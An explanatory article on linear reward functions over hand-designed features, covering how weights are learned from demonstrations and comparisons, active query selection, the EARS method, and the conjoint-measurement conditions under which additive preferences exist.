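# Linear reward functions over hand-designed features and how well they represent human preferences

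## What a linear reward over chosen features is

A linear reward function over hand-designed features scores behaviour by a weighted sum of measurements. A designer picks a short list of features to measure, such as speed or distance to the nearest car, and writes a formula for each. Robotics researchers use the score to tell a machine which of two ways of acting is better, and also to model what a particular person wants. The model is convenient because, once the designer has chosen the features, learning what somebody prefers only requires estimating a few weights.

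The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Textbook problems come with the reward already written. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered highway driving, a task for which nobody knows how to write the reward. They could drive, and they could list what a driver cares about, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, staying away from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. But they did not believe they could state how much of one thing a good driver gives up for another. With a linear reward, the designer lists these features and the machine learns the trade-offs between them.

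### The formula

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In a simple driving simulator it might be eight numbers: the position (two numbers), heading and speed of each of two cars. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a single drive, and so a sequence of states. A feature is a number computed from a state or a trajectory that measures one thing a person may care about. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the matching list of weights. The reward of the state is then

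r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The reward of a whole trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards of its states. Since the weights stay the same from one moment to the next, they come out of the sum:

R(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over all the states in τ.

The score for a drive of any length therefore depends only on its d feature totals, so two drives with equal totals get equal scores even if they differ in other ways. When outcomes are random, Abbeel and Ng use expected totals instead. They also multiply rewards by a discount factor so that later ones count for less. The value of a way of behaving is still w times a list of expected feature totals, now discounted.

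"Linear" describes how the features combine, so the features themselves can be any nonlinear functions the designer chooses. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses four features for a car that shares a three-lane road with one other car. The table below gives these features and their totals for two invented drives. The lane formula follows *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019). Katz and colleagues print it without the minus sign in the exponent, evidently by mistake, since the score would then rise as the car strayed from its lane.

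| Feature | Value at one moment | Total, hanging back | Total, overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | e^(−30d²), with d the distance to the nearest lane centre | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Speed | −(v − 1)², with v the speed and 1 the target | −0.54 | 0.00 |
| Heading | sin θ, with θ = 90° for straight ahead | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Distance to the other car | −e^(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), with Δx the gap across the road and Δy the gap along it | −0.15 | −1.32 |

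Each drive has three moments, and in both a slower car is ahead in the middle lane. Lane centres in this simulator are 0.17 units apart. In the first drive, our car stays in the centre of the middle lane, pointing straight ahead and one unit behind the other car. It slows down, with speeds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 at the three moments. In the second drive, our car holds the target speed and overtakes on the left. At the second moment it straddles the lane line, turned ten degrees and 0.5 units behind the other car. At the third it is in the left lane, level with the other car.

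For a cautious person with weights (1, 1, 1, 2), in the order of the table, hanging back scores 3.00 − 0.54 + 3.00 − 0.30 = 5.16 and overtaking scores 3.15. For a hurried person with weights (1, 6, 1, 1), hanging back scores 2.61 and overtaking scores 4.47. The measurements are the same for both people, so the change in weights alone reverses the order. If the other three weights are all 1, overtaking scores higher once the weight on speed passes about 2.6.

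Doubling all the cautious person's weights changes the scores to 10.32 and 6.30, and hanging back still ranks higher. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes a ranking, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore treat that direction as a point on a sphere of radius 1, so a problem with four weights has only three free numbers.

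A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its feature, so the hurried person's 6 doesn't mean that speed matters six times as much as lane keeping. Bıyık and colleagues rescale their features so that each varies by the same amount when the car acts at random. The driving features in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) include a lane-keeping average divided by about 0.153 and a speed average divided by about 0.422. A weight of 1 on the rescaled lane-keeping feature is equivalent to a weight of about 6.5 on the raw average.

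### What the formula takes for granted

Four assumptions sit inside r(s) = w·φ(s), and they can fail separately.

One assumption of a linear reward is that its list of features is complete. The reward gives equal scores to any two trips by a self-driving car that differ only in something the designer left out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that counts progress toward the destination and ignores the passenger's experience. A car trained on it may accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers hate, without lowering its score.

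The formula also needs each feature to have the right shape. The speed feature above gives −0.25 both at half the target speed and at one and a half times the target. A driver who minds going too fast more than going too slowly cannot express that through the weight, because it scales both penalties equally. The feature for the other car has a similar problem. Two cars in exactly the same spot score −1, while a car level with another in the next lane, which is common on a highway, scores −0.82. No weight can express the view that overtaking is fine and crashing is terrible, because raising the penalty for one raises it for the other.

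A designer who is unsure of the curve's shape can split the measurement into intervals and give each its own feature. Abbeel and Ng did this with the distance to the nearest car in the lane. They divided it into ten steps of one car length each, and each step's feature equaled 1 when the distance fell in that step and 0 otherwise. The weights can then represent any step function over those ten steps, but there are ten weights to learn instead of one.

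The features must also add up without interacting, so holding the target speed earns the same reward on an empty road as it does beside another car. That is close enough for many preferences, but Knox and colleagues give an example where it may not be. Success might require both reaching the destination and having no collision, but a sum of an arrival feature and a collision feature gives credit for arriving even after a crash.

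Finally, the value of a whole trajectory must be the sum of the rewards at each moment. Knox and colleagues consider a feature that rewards progress in proportion to the distance covered, and compare two ride services, one that always drops its passenger halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half a trip's progress, so the feature scores them equally, but Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the service that cancels. The first half of a journey is worth little without the second, and a running total of distance can't reflect that.

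A designer can avoid this last assumption by defining features on the whole trajectory. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* has features for the closest approach to the other car and for the lane where the drive ends. In a task where a robot tosses an object at baskets, Bıyık and colleagues use the object's greatest height and the number of flips it makes. None of these features is a sum over moments. The reward is still R = w·Φ, but Φ can now be any list of numbers describing the trajectory.

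Katz and colleagues sum their features over the drive, while Bıyık and colleagues average them. This choice doesn't affect the ranking of drives of equal length, but it can change the ranking when lengths differ. Under the cautious weights, every extra moment spent driving straight in the centre of a lane, at the target speed and far from other cars, adds 2 points to the sum, so a longer drive of this kind scores higher than a shorter one just because it lasts longer.

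A learned reward may rank two drives wrongly for any of three reasons. The weights may be wrong, a feature may be missing or have a bad shape, or the rule for combining features may be wrong because the person's preference involves an interaction that a sum leaves out. More answers from the person change only the weights, so they can correct the first fault but not the other two.

The division between features and rule depends on the designer's choices. Abbeel and Ng call the linear assumption "fairly unrestrictive" when the features are rich enough. They note that in the extreme case, with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a weighted sum can match any reward function. The features then contain no knowledge about driving, and the learner must find one weight per pair. The total reward is still a sum over time, because even this reward is assigned one moment at a time.

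### Choices with some noise in them

So far a person with weights w always picks the drive with the higher score. Real people hesitate and slip, and give different answers to the same question on different days. The usual repair is to make the choice a matter of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It gives 50 per cent when the difference is zero and approaches 100 per cent as the difference grows. Bıyık and colleagues describe a person who chooses this way as "noisily rational" and trace the model to work in psychology, neuroscience and the study of travel demand. For the two drives above, the cautious person's rewards differ by 2.01, so under the model that person hangs back 88 per cent of the time, while the hurried person does so 13 per cent of the time.

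The calculation depends only on the difference between the two lists of totals. In the example, this difference is (0.19, −0.54, 0.02, 1.17), so an answer to the question gives information about the weights only through those four numbers.

When choices are noisy, the length of the weight vector matters too. Doubling the cautious person's weights doesn't change the ranking but raises the probability from 88 to 98 per cent. The vector's direction now represents what the person wants, and its length how reliably they choose it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) caps the length at 1 because stretching the vector doesn't change any true preference. With the raw features used here, that cap would keep anyone's probability of hanging back below about 79 per cent, however strongly they prefer it. A separate multiplier on the reward,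 the temperature parameter β in *Asking Easy Questions*, removes this limit and lets the designer set the noise directly.

Bıyık and colleagues extend the model to people who would rather not choose by adding an "About Equal" answer. How often people give this answer depends on the smallest difference they can notice. At the setting used in simulation, a person comparing two drives with the same reward answers "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each drive 27 per cent of the time. The cautious person, comparing the two drives in the table, would answer "About Equal" 22 per cent of the time and pick overtaking 5 per cent of the time.

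Suppose someone answers by a firm rule that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. A logistic fit treats the answers that don't match as mistakes and tends toward a shorter weight vector, which describes a person who is half guessing. The fit may therefore make a firm preference that the formula can't express look much like a vague preference that it can.

### Where the form came from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the linear form to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their reason was mostly computational. With a short list of possible states, a program can look for a separate reward for each one. With continuous quantities such as position and speed, there are infinitely many states, so the program must find an entire function. As Juneja (2020)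 recounts the argument, the fully general solution would need the calculus of variations, which is hard to turn into a workable algorithm. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state. The value of any course of action is then also linear in the weights, so linear programming, a fast standard method, can find them.

They knew that this form could not represent some rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, Skanda Vaidyanath explains that they therefore did not require the demonstrated behaviour to be the best in every state, but counted each shortfall double in the objective.

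Abbeel and Ng used the same form four years later and added the driving example. They divided one of their test worlds, a grid of 16,384 cells, into 64 square blocks with one feature per block, so the learner had only 64 weights to find. They also considered true rewards that are only nearly linear, equal to w·φ(s) plus an error that varies from state to state. Their method then does worse than the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. This bound is reassuring if the features miss something small everywhere, but much weaker if they miss something enormous in a few states, such as a collision.

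Later writers give much the same reasons. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) cites the fact that a linear reward has fewer unknowns and is linear in its parameters. Shi and Knox add that people can read a linear reward, and that their method of narrowing down the weights makes sense only in a linear setting. The linear form is still the standard way to state the problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, defines inverse reinforcement learning with known features and a weight for each. People who write rewards by hand also commonly use this form. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight papers on autonomous driving about how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started with a linear function and then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

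## How weights are learned from demonstrations and comparisons

A person can reveal their weights by choosing between two trajectories or by demonstrating the task while a machine records it. Both kinds of evidence rule out some weight vectors. The set of all possible weight vectors is called the weight space, and each point in it represents one candidate preference.

### From one comparison to a cone

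Suppose two features, speed and smoothness, describe every drive, and somebody prefers drive A to drive B. Then w·Φ(A) is greater than w·Φ(B), which is the same as

w·ψ > 0, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B).

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) explains that an answer without noise reveals only the sign of w·ψ. With two features, the weight vectors with w·ψ = 0 form a straight line through the origin, at right angles to ψ. The learner keeps the weight vectors on the side of the line that matches the answer, a region called a half-space, and discards the rest. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more features it becomes a flat surface of higher dimension.

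Suppose A is one point faster than B and two points less smooth, so ψ = (1, −2). Choosing A means w₁ − 2w₂ > 0, so a point of speed is worth more than two points of smoothness. In another pair, the same person picks a drive that is one point slower and four points smoother. Now ψ = (−1, 4), so −w₁ + 4w₂ > 0, and a point of speed is worth less than four points of smoothness. Together, the two answers imply that both weights are positive and that w₁/w₂ is between 2 and 4. The weight vectors consistent with both answers form a wedge about 12.5 degrees wide, with its tip at the origin.

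A question with difference (1, −3) now splits that range. If the person takes the faster drive, the ratio is between 3 and 4, and otherwise it is between 2 and 3. Questions with difference (1, −1) or (1, −5) would waste the person's time, because anyone whose ratio is between 2 and 4 would take the faster drive in the first case and refuse it in the second.

With more features, the wedge becomes a cone with flat sides. This cone is the feasible region, the set of weight vectors that agree with every comparison so far. It is convex, meaning that any average of two weight vectors in the region is also in it, because the average of two positive numbers is positive. The region is therefore a single connected piece, and linear programming can quickly find a point in it or show that no weights agree with all the answers.

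Under the logistic choice model, each answer multiplies a candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, so no single answer eliminates a candidate. For example, the model gives a person with weights (3.9, 1) a 71 per cent chance of picking the faster drive in the (1, −3) question, and a person with weights (2.1, 1) a 29 per cent chance. If the person being asked picks the faster drive, the odds shift toward (3.9, 1) by a factor of about 2.5.

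### Why demonstrations leave the weights ambiguous

A demonstration works like a set of comparisons in which the person prefers their own trajectory to every available alternative. Suppose a road allows three drives, whose total speed and smoothness are (3, 0) for the fast drive, (2, 4) for the moderate one and (1, 6) for the gentle one. Someone who takes the moderate drive prefers it to the fast one, a difference of (−1, 4), and to the gentle one, a difference of (1, −2). This one demonstration produces the same wedge as the two comparisons above.

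*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the "behavioral equivalence class" of a policy, or rule for choosing actions, as the set of rewards under which that policy is the best one. For linear rewards, this set is an intersection of half-spaces. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same constraints to choose demonstrations from which a person can work out a robot's weights.

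Repeating the demonstration on the same road adds no information, because people with ratios of 2.1 and 3.9 both take the moderate drive every time. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this among three sources of ambiguity. The other two are the freedom to rescale the weights and the constant reward, which fits any demonstration because it makes all behaviour equally good.

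A different road can distinguish the two people, for instance one that offers a choice with difference (1, −3). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator's choices include a certain amount of randomness.

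When several rewards fit the data, researchers often add constraints until only one remains, a practice described in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). This produces a definite answer, but the choice among the rewards that fit comes from the added constraints, not from the person's behaviour.

### Matching features instead of finding the weights

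Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true weights. Their method looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Write μ for the learner's totals and μ_E for the demonstrator's. Under a linear reward, the two policies have values w·μ and w·μ_E, so

|w·μ − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the totals are within ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε. For example, if the totals differ by (0.03, −0.04), a distance of 0.05, no weight vector of length 1 can make the two policies' values differ by more than 0.05. The bound holds for all such vectors, so the learner doesn't need to identify the demonstrator's.

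To find such a policy, the program starts with an arbitrary one. It computes the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, and repeats. When the widest margin drops to ε, some mixture of the policies comes within ε of the demonstrator's totals. The machine follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random before each drive.

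Abbeel and Ng also give an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 19,000. They needed far fewer in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The program ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. In the "nice" style, the driver spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, and so did the learned policy. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit other cars and was in collision 12 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the learned policy.

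The learned weights are less reliable than the learned driving. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The program gave the right lane a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, although nothing in the style favours left over right. The demonstrator and the program both spent all their time in the middle lane, so the data could not correct those two weights. The weights therefore don't show the driver's opinion of the right lane.

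### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, because different mixtures of behaviour can have the same averages. Alternating between the fast and gentle drives gives average totals of (2, 3), and so would always taking some fourth drive with exactly those totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the candidates by a general principle. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature averages, they take the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out. It expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

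P(τ) = e^(w·Φ(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(w·Φ) over all possible trajectories. This is the logistic choice model extended from two options to many.

The program then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights is simple:

gradient = (average feature totals in the demonstrations) − (average totals the model predicts).

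If people drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Learning stops when the model's feature averages match people's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

Suppose a driver makes ten trips on the three-drive road and takes the moderate drive eight times, the fast one once and the gentle one once. The averages are 2.0 for speed and 3.8 for smoothness. With both weights at zero, the model gives each drive a one-third chance and predicts averages of 2.0 and 3.33. The gradient is the observed averages minus the predicted ones, or (0, 0.47), so the smoothness weight rises first. That makes the gentle drive too likely and pulls the predicted speed below 2.0, so the speed weight starts to rise too. The weights settle at about 6.2 for speed and 2.1 for smoothness, a ratio of 3. With seven moderate trips, two fast and one gentle, the ratio would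 be 3.2.

Demonstrations from someone who always chooses the drive they like best only narrow the ratio of the weights to between 2 and 4, but occasional mistakes allow it to be estimated as a single number. This extra precision comes from the noise model, which assumes that people mistakenly choose a drive more often when they like it nearly as much as the best one. If a closed road caused the unusual trips, the estimate would look just as precise but would be wrong.

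When outcomes are certain, the log-probability has a single peak, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower one. Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted averages with one sweep backward from the possible end points and one forward from the start, because a real map has too many possible routes to list.

They tested the method on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each kind. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one on average, against 72 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. An earlier method that learns weights by maximising a margin reached 75 per cent.

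### Choosing which question to ask

Randomly drawn comparisons may leave a person's weights uncertain, however many are collected. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) distinguish predicting a person's answers from recovering their weights. With error-free answers to randomly drawn pairs, a learner can soon predict answers to other pairs drawn the same way, but it may not recover the weights. For example, if there are two features and the options in every pair differ by (1, −1) or (1, −5), everyone whose first weight is between 1 and 5 times their second gives the same answers. In the worst case, noise makes prediction hard too, because answers about nearly equal options are close to random. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner that can choose its own pairs can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

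*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a method called volume removal to choose which pairs of trajectories to compare. The program keeps a probability distribution over weights and calculates how much of it each answer to a possible question would remove. It then asks the question whose less informative answer removes the most. It also generates the trajectories itself by computing control inputs that obey the physics of the car, so it isn't limited to recorded drives. In simulated driving, this converged on the right reward faster than methods that don't choose their questions or don't generate their own trajectories.

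Planning the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so the program picks one at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh restate a bound showing that this method removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible series if it asks three times as many questions. The wait between questions is a practical problem, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate ten at once and drop near-duplicates, which saves time but takes more questions overall.

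Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues showed that the volume removal formula gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical trajectories. Every candidate weight vector gives each answer a probability of one half, so the formula counts half the distribution as removed, although the answer provides no information about the weights. The formula can also favour options that are nearly identical. If a person's preferred speed is known only to lie between 0 and 10 metres per second, the robot would ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, and few people could tell the difference.

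Their remedy is to maximise information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's. For two identical drives, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the candidates predict A with certainty and the other half predict B with certainty, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can give.

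This rule favours questions with large differences because their answers are much more reliable. Someone with weights (2.5, 1) picks the smoother drive only 62 per cent of the time when the difference is (1, −3), but 99 per cent of the time when it is (10, −30), even though both questions cut the weight space along the same line.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the information-gain rule with 15 people in driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Under the same framework, each question can be given a penalty, and the robot stops asking once the penalty for the best remaining question exceeds the information it is expected to bring.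 *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons that the robot chooses.

Informative questions can also be bizarre. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the person must choose between a car that crashes repeatedly into its neighbour and one that leaves the road and starts driving backward. They prefer to draw two plausible but different weight vectors, compute the best trajectory for each, and ask the person to compare the two. This yields somewhat less information, but the trajectories are ones a driver might want.

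*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that choosing questions mainly by uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal. On the three-drive road, every ratio between 2 and 4 leads to the moderate drive, so a robot that will only use that road gains nothing by narrowing the ratio further within that range.

### Cutting the feasible region through its centre

Shi and Knox work directly with the feasible region instead of using probabilities. At each step, their program computes a centre of the region and constructs a question whose dividing surface passes through that centre. It then generates two sets of outcomes with the required difference, scaled so that the amounts are meaningful to the person. In the two-feature example, each answer halves the range of possible ratios, so seven more answers would narrow a range of 2 to 4 to one less than 0.02 wide.

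With n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. This is because each cut removes at least a fixed share of the region's volume. Halving the region's width in all n directions shrinks its volume by a factor of 2ⁿ, which takes a number of cuts proportional to n. For four features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log κ is about 24. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises it only to about 33. The actual number of questions is n log κ multiplied by a constant that the theory does not specify, and Shi and Knox report no experiments.

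They count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Every question cuts through the inside of the region, so some weights survive whichever answer the person gives. But this also means that conflicting answers can't warn of a problem. One mistaken answer permanently discards the true weights. If the person's preferences don't fit any weighted sum, the program will still end with a small region and no sign that anything is wrong. A few repeated or redundant questions, such as (1, −1) in the example, would make the process less efficient but might reveal either problem.

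### Learning from imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a similar idea with EARS, a method that learns a reward without running the robot or the simulator. Two copies of the language model Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of features as code. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a trajectory. EARS then draws totals at random from those ranges and treats each list of totals as an imagined trajectory, whether or not it is physically possible.

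When answers contain no errors, the program chooses a question by finding the smallest and largest values of w·ψ in the feasible region for each pair of trajectories. If one value is negative and the other positive, different weights in the region rank the pair differently. The program selects the pair with the widest gap between the two values. The trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features so that they are easier to compare. This restriction assumes that the trade-off between two features doesn't depend on the values of the others. Linear programming then finds weights that fit the answers. If the answers are noisy, the program fits a logistic model instead.

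The tests covered three tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling automated cars on a highway. Each task had two true rewards, and the table gives four of the six resulting cases. The score compares how the learned and true rewards rank 500 simulated trajectories. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. In the last two columns, Gemini worked from a detailed description of the true reward.

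| Task and what the true reward favours | EARS, 2,000 noisy answers from the true reward | EARS, answers from Gemini | Gemini writes the reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and steady rules | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

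Gemini did better at comparing outcomes than at writing a formula in three of these four cases, and by a wide margin in one. The other pandemic reward adds a penalty for tightening rules while infections are low. For that reward, EARS scored 0.73 with the true reward's answers but only 0.32 with Gemini's, so the quality of the answers probably explains much of the gap. In the other traffic case, Gemini's answers led to a score of only 0.20, compared with 0.17 when it wrote the formula directly.

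The scores depended on the features as well as the answers. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designed features with the simulator's raw variables, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. EARS needed no more answers than two methods that trained neural networks on real trajectories, and it often did better with the same number.

The scores in the first column call for some caution. The true rewards apply to real sequences of states, so the researchers couldn't use them to evaluate an imagined list of totals. They therefore trained a substitute model to reproduce the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for scoring, which indirectly gave EARS information about the test. EARS also used 1,000 or 2,000 answers per reward in these runs, far more than the 30 that Bıyık and colleagues asked of each person. No human answered any of the questions,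 and we don't yet know whether people can judge trajectories that could never happen.

### What depends on linearity

The feature-matching guarantee depends on linearity most heavily. It holds only if the expected feature totals determine the value of behaviour. If a carsick passenger dislikes surging and no feature measures it, matching those totals does not limit how much worse off the passenger could be.

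Convexity only requires the reward to be linear in the weights, so changing the features preserves the cone, the linear programs and the single peak in Ziebart and colleagues' method. All three are lost if the program must also learn the features, as a neural network does.

Few questions are needed, partly because of convexity and partly because there are few weights. Giving a linear reward a separate feature for every state and action preserves convexity, but n becomes enormous, as does n log κ. Choosing questions actively doesn't require a linear reward. For noisy answers, EARS picks its questions with a group of small neural networks and fits the linear weights only at the end.

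Weights are easy to interpret only if the features add up without interacting. Ziebart and colleagues converted their taxi drivers' weights into seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour for interstate driving. Each additional road segment on a route then carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds, whatever its length. No single figure would be right for a driver who minds extra segments only at rush hour. The features must also mean something to the reader, as hand-designed features usually do.

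Any reward defined on states, linear or not, can score behaviour in a new setting. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights from trips to many different destinations. Linearity makes recalculation quick, because once a program has the feature totals for a policy, finding its value for another person takes one multiplication per feature. But ambiguity left in the weights can cause problems in new settings. A robot that has watched only the three-drive road can copy its owner perfectly there and still have no basis for deciding whether to give up three points of smoothness for one more point of speed on a new road.

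## What preferences must be like for a weighted sum to exist

Learning somebody's weights only makes sense if some weights fit their preferences. Economists and psychologists worked out when this is possible in the 1950s and 1960s, partly because they wanted to measure things such as pain or intelligence. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, their introduction to decisions with several criteria, that length is easy to measure. We can lay copies of a standard rod end to end and count them, which we can't do with patients' pain. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey used trade-offs instead in their 1964 paper *Simultaneous conjoint measurement*. If one aspect of an option gets worse, the improvement in another aspect that exactly makes up for it can serve as the measuring rod.

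### Preferential independence

An additive value is a sum with one term per feature:

V = v₁(φ₁) + v₂(φ₂) + … + v_n(φ_n).

Each v can be any function of its own feature. The linear reward w·φ is the special case in which every v is a straight line.

If two drives are equally smooth, the smoothness term adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which drive scores higher. An additive score can therefore represent a person's preferences only if their ranking of the two drives stays the same when both become equally rough. This condition, called preferential independence, requires that preferences over some features do not change with the fixed level of the others. A passenger who likes speed on dry roads but dislikes it in the rain violates it. A researcher can look for violations by asking for the same comparison at two levels of the shared feature.

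In 1960, Gérard Debreu proved that independence is also nearly enough. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) restates and extends the theorem. Suppose that at least three features matter to the person and that each can vary continuously, as speed does. Then a continuous additive value exists exactly when the person can compare any two options, the comparisons are transitive, preferential independence holds and the preferences are continuous. Preferences are continuous if a small enough change in the features never reverses a strict preference. People who would accept no loss of safety for any gain in speed don't have continuous preferences.

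The person's preferences determine the additive value V, up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. They therefore also determine the shape of each curve, so the designer can't choose it freely.

In 1971, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky replaced continuity with two algebraic conditions. The first, solvability, requires that if one level of a feature makes an option better than some alternative and another level makes it worse, a third level makes the two equally good. The second, the Archimedean condition, rules out differences so large that no number of repeated smaller ones can match them. Wakker proves that this version covers every case that Debreu's does, and some others. He also warns that these technical conditions are stronger than they look. No observation can refute continuity alone, but he gives an example in which observations compatible with each condition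 separately refute the conditions taken together.

### Why two features need an extra condition

With only two features, independence rules out very little. It holds for anyone who prefers more speed at every level of smoothness and more smoothness at every speed. The invented scores below describe such a person.

| | Rough | Fair | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 4 |
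| Fast | 2 | 4 | 5 |

This person is indifferent between a slow, fair drive and a medium, rough one, and also between a medium, smooth drive and a fast, fair one. An additive value would have to satisfy

v₁(slow) + v₂(fair) = v₁(medium) + v₂(rough)

v₁(medium) + v₂(smooth) = v₁(fast) + v₂(fair).

Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives v₁(slow) + v₂(smooth) = v₁(fast) + v₂(rough). But the person strictly prefers the slow, smooth drive, by 3 to 2, so no additive value function can represent these preferences.

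The Thomsen condition rules out such cases by requiring the third indifference whenever the first two hold. Wakker shows that for two continuous features, an additive value exists exactly when the preferences meet this condition and the earlier ones. A stronger condition, triple cancellation, can replace both the Thomsen condition and independence.

A third feature makes the extra condition unnecessary because differences in the other two can be measured against it. Suppose the passenger also cares about the fare, and a certain discount makes a slow, rough ride as good as a medium-speed, rough ride at full price. By independence, the same discount makes up for a slow ride instead of a medium-speed one at any level of smoothness. At full price, the passenger is indifferent between the medium-speed, rough ride and the slow, fair one. The discount therefore also makes up exactly for a rough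 ride instead of a fair one, and by independence it does so at any speed.

The other indifference is between a medium-speed, smooth ride and a fast, fair one. The first is as good as a slow, smooth ride with the discount, and the second is as good as a fast, rough ride with the discount. Removing the discount from both discounted rides leaves them equally good, so a slow, smooth ride must be as good as a fast, rough one. This is the indifference that the Thomsen condition requires. Continuity ensures that a discount of the right size exists, provided fares vary widely enough.

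### Curved values and linear ones

A linear value requires a stronger kind of independence than the conditions above. Adding the same amount of a feature to both options must never change the preference between them, even if they started with different amounts of that feature.

Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example where this fails. A sensible person may prefer three pairs of pants and no jackets to three jackets and no pants, yet prefer three of each to six pairs of pants. The second comparison adds three pairs of pants to both sides of the first, but the preference reverses. In a linear score, pants would have to be worth more than jackets to match the first choice and less to match the second. An additive value function can represent both choices. With 1.1√p + √j, where p is the number of pairs of pants and j the number of jackets, the scores are 1.91 against 1.73 in the first comparison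 and 3.64 against 2.69 in the second.

A designer can fix this by using the square roots as features, which makes the value linear again. This works because the value was already a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. When preferential independence fails, no such sum can represent the preferences, so reshaping features one at a time can't help.

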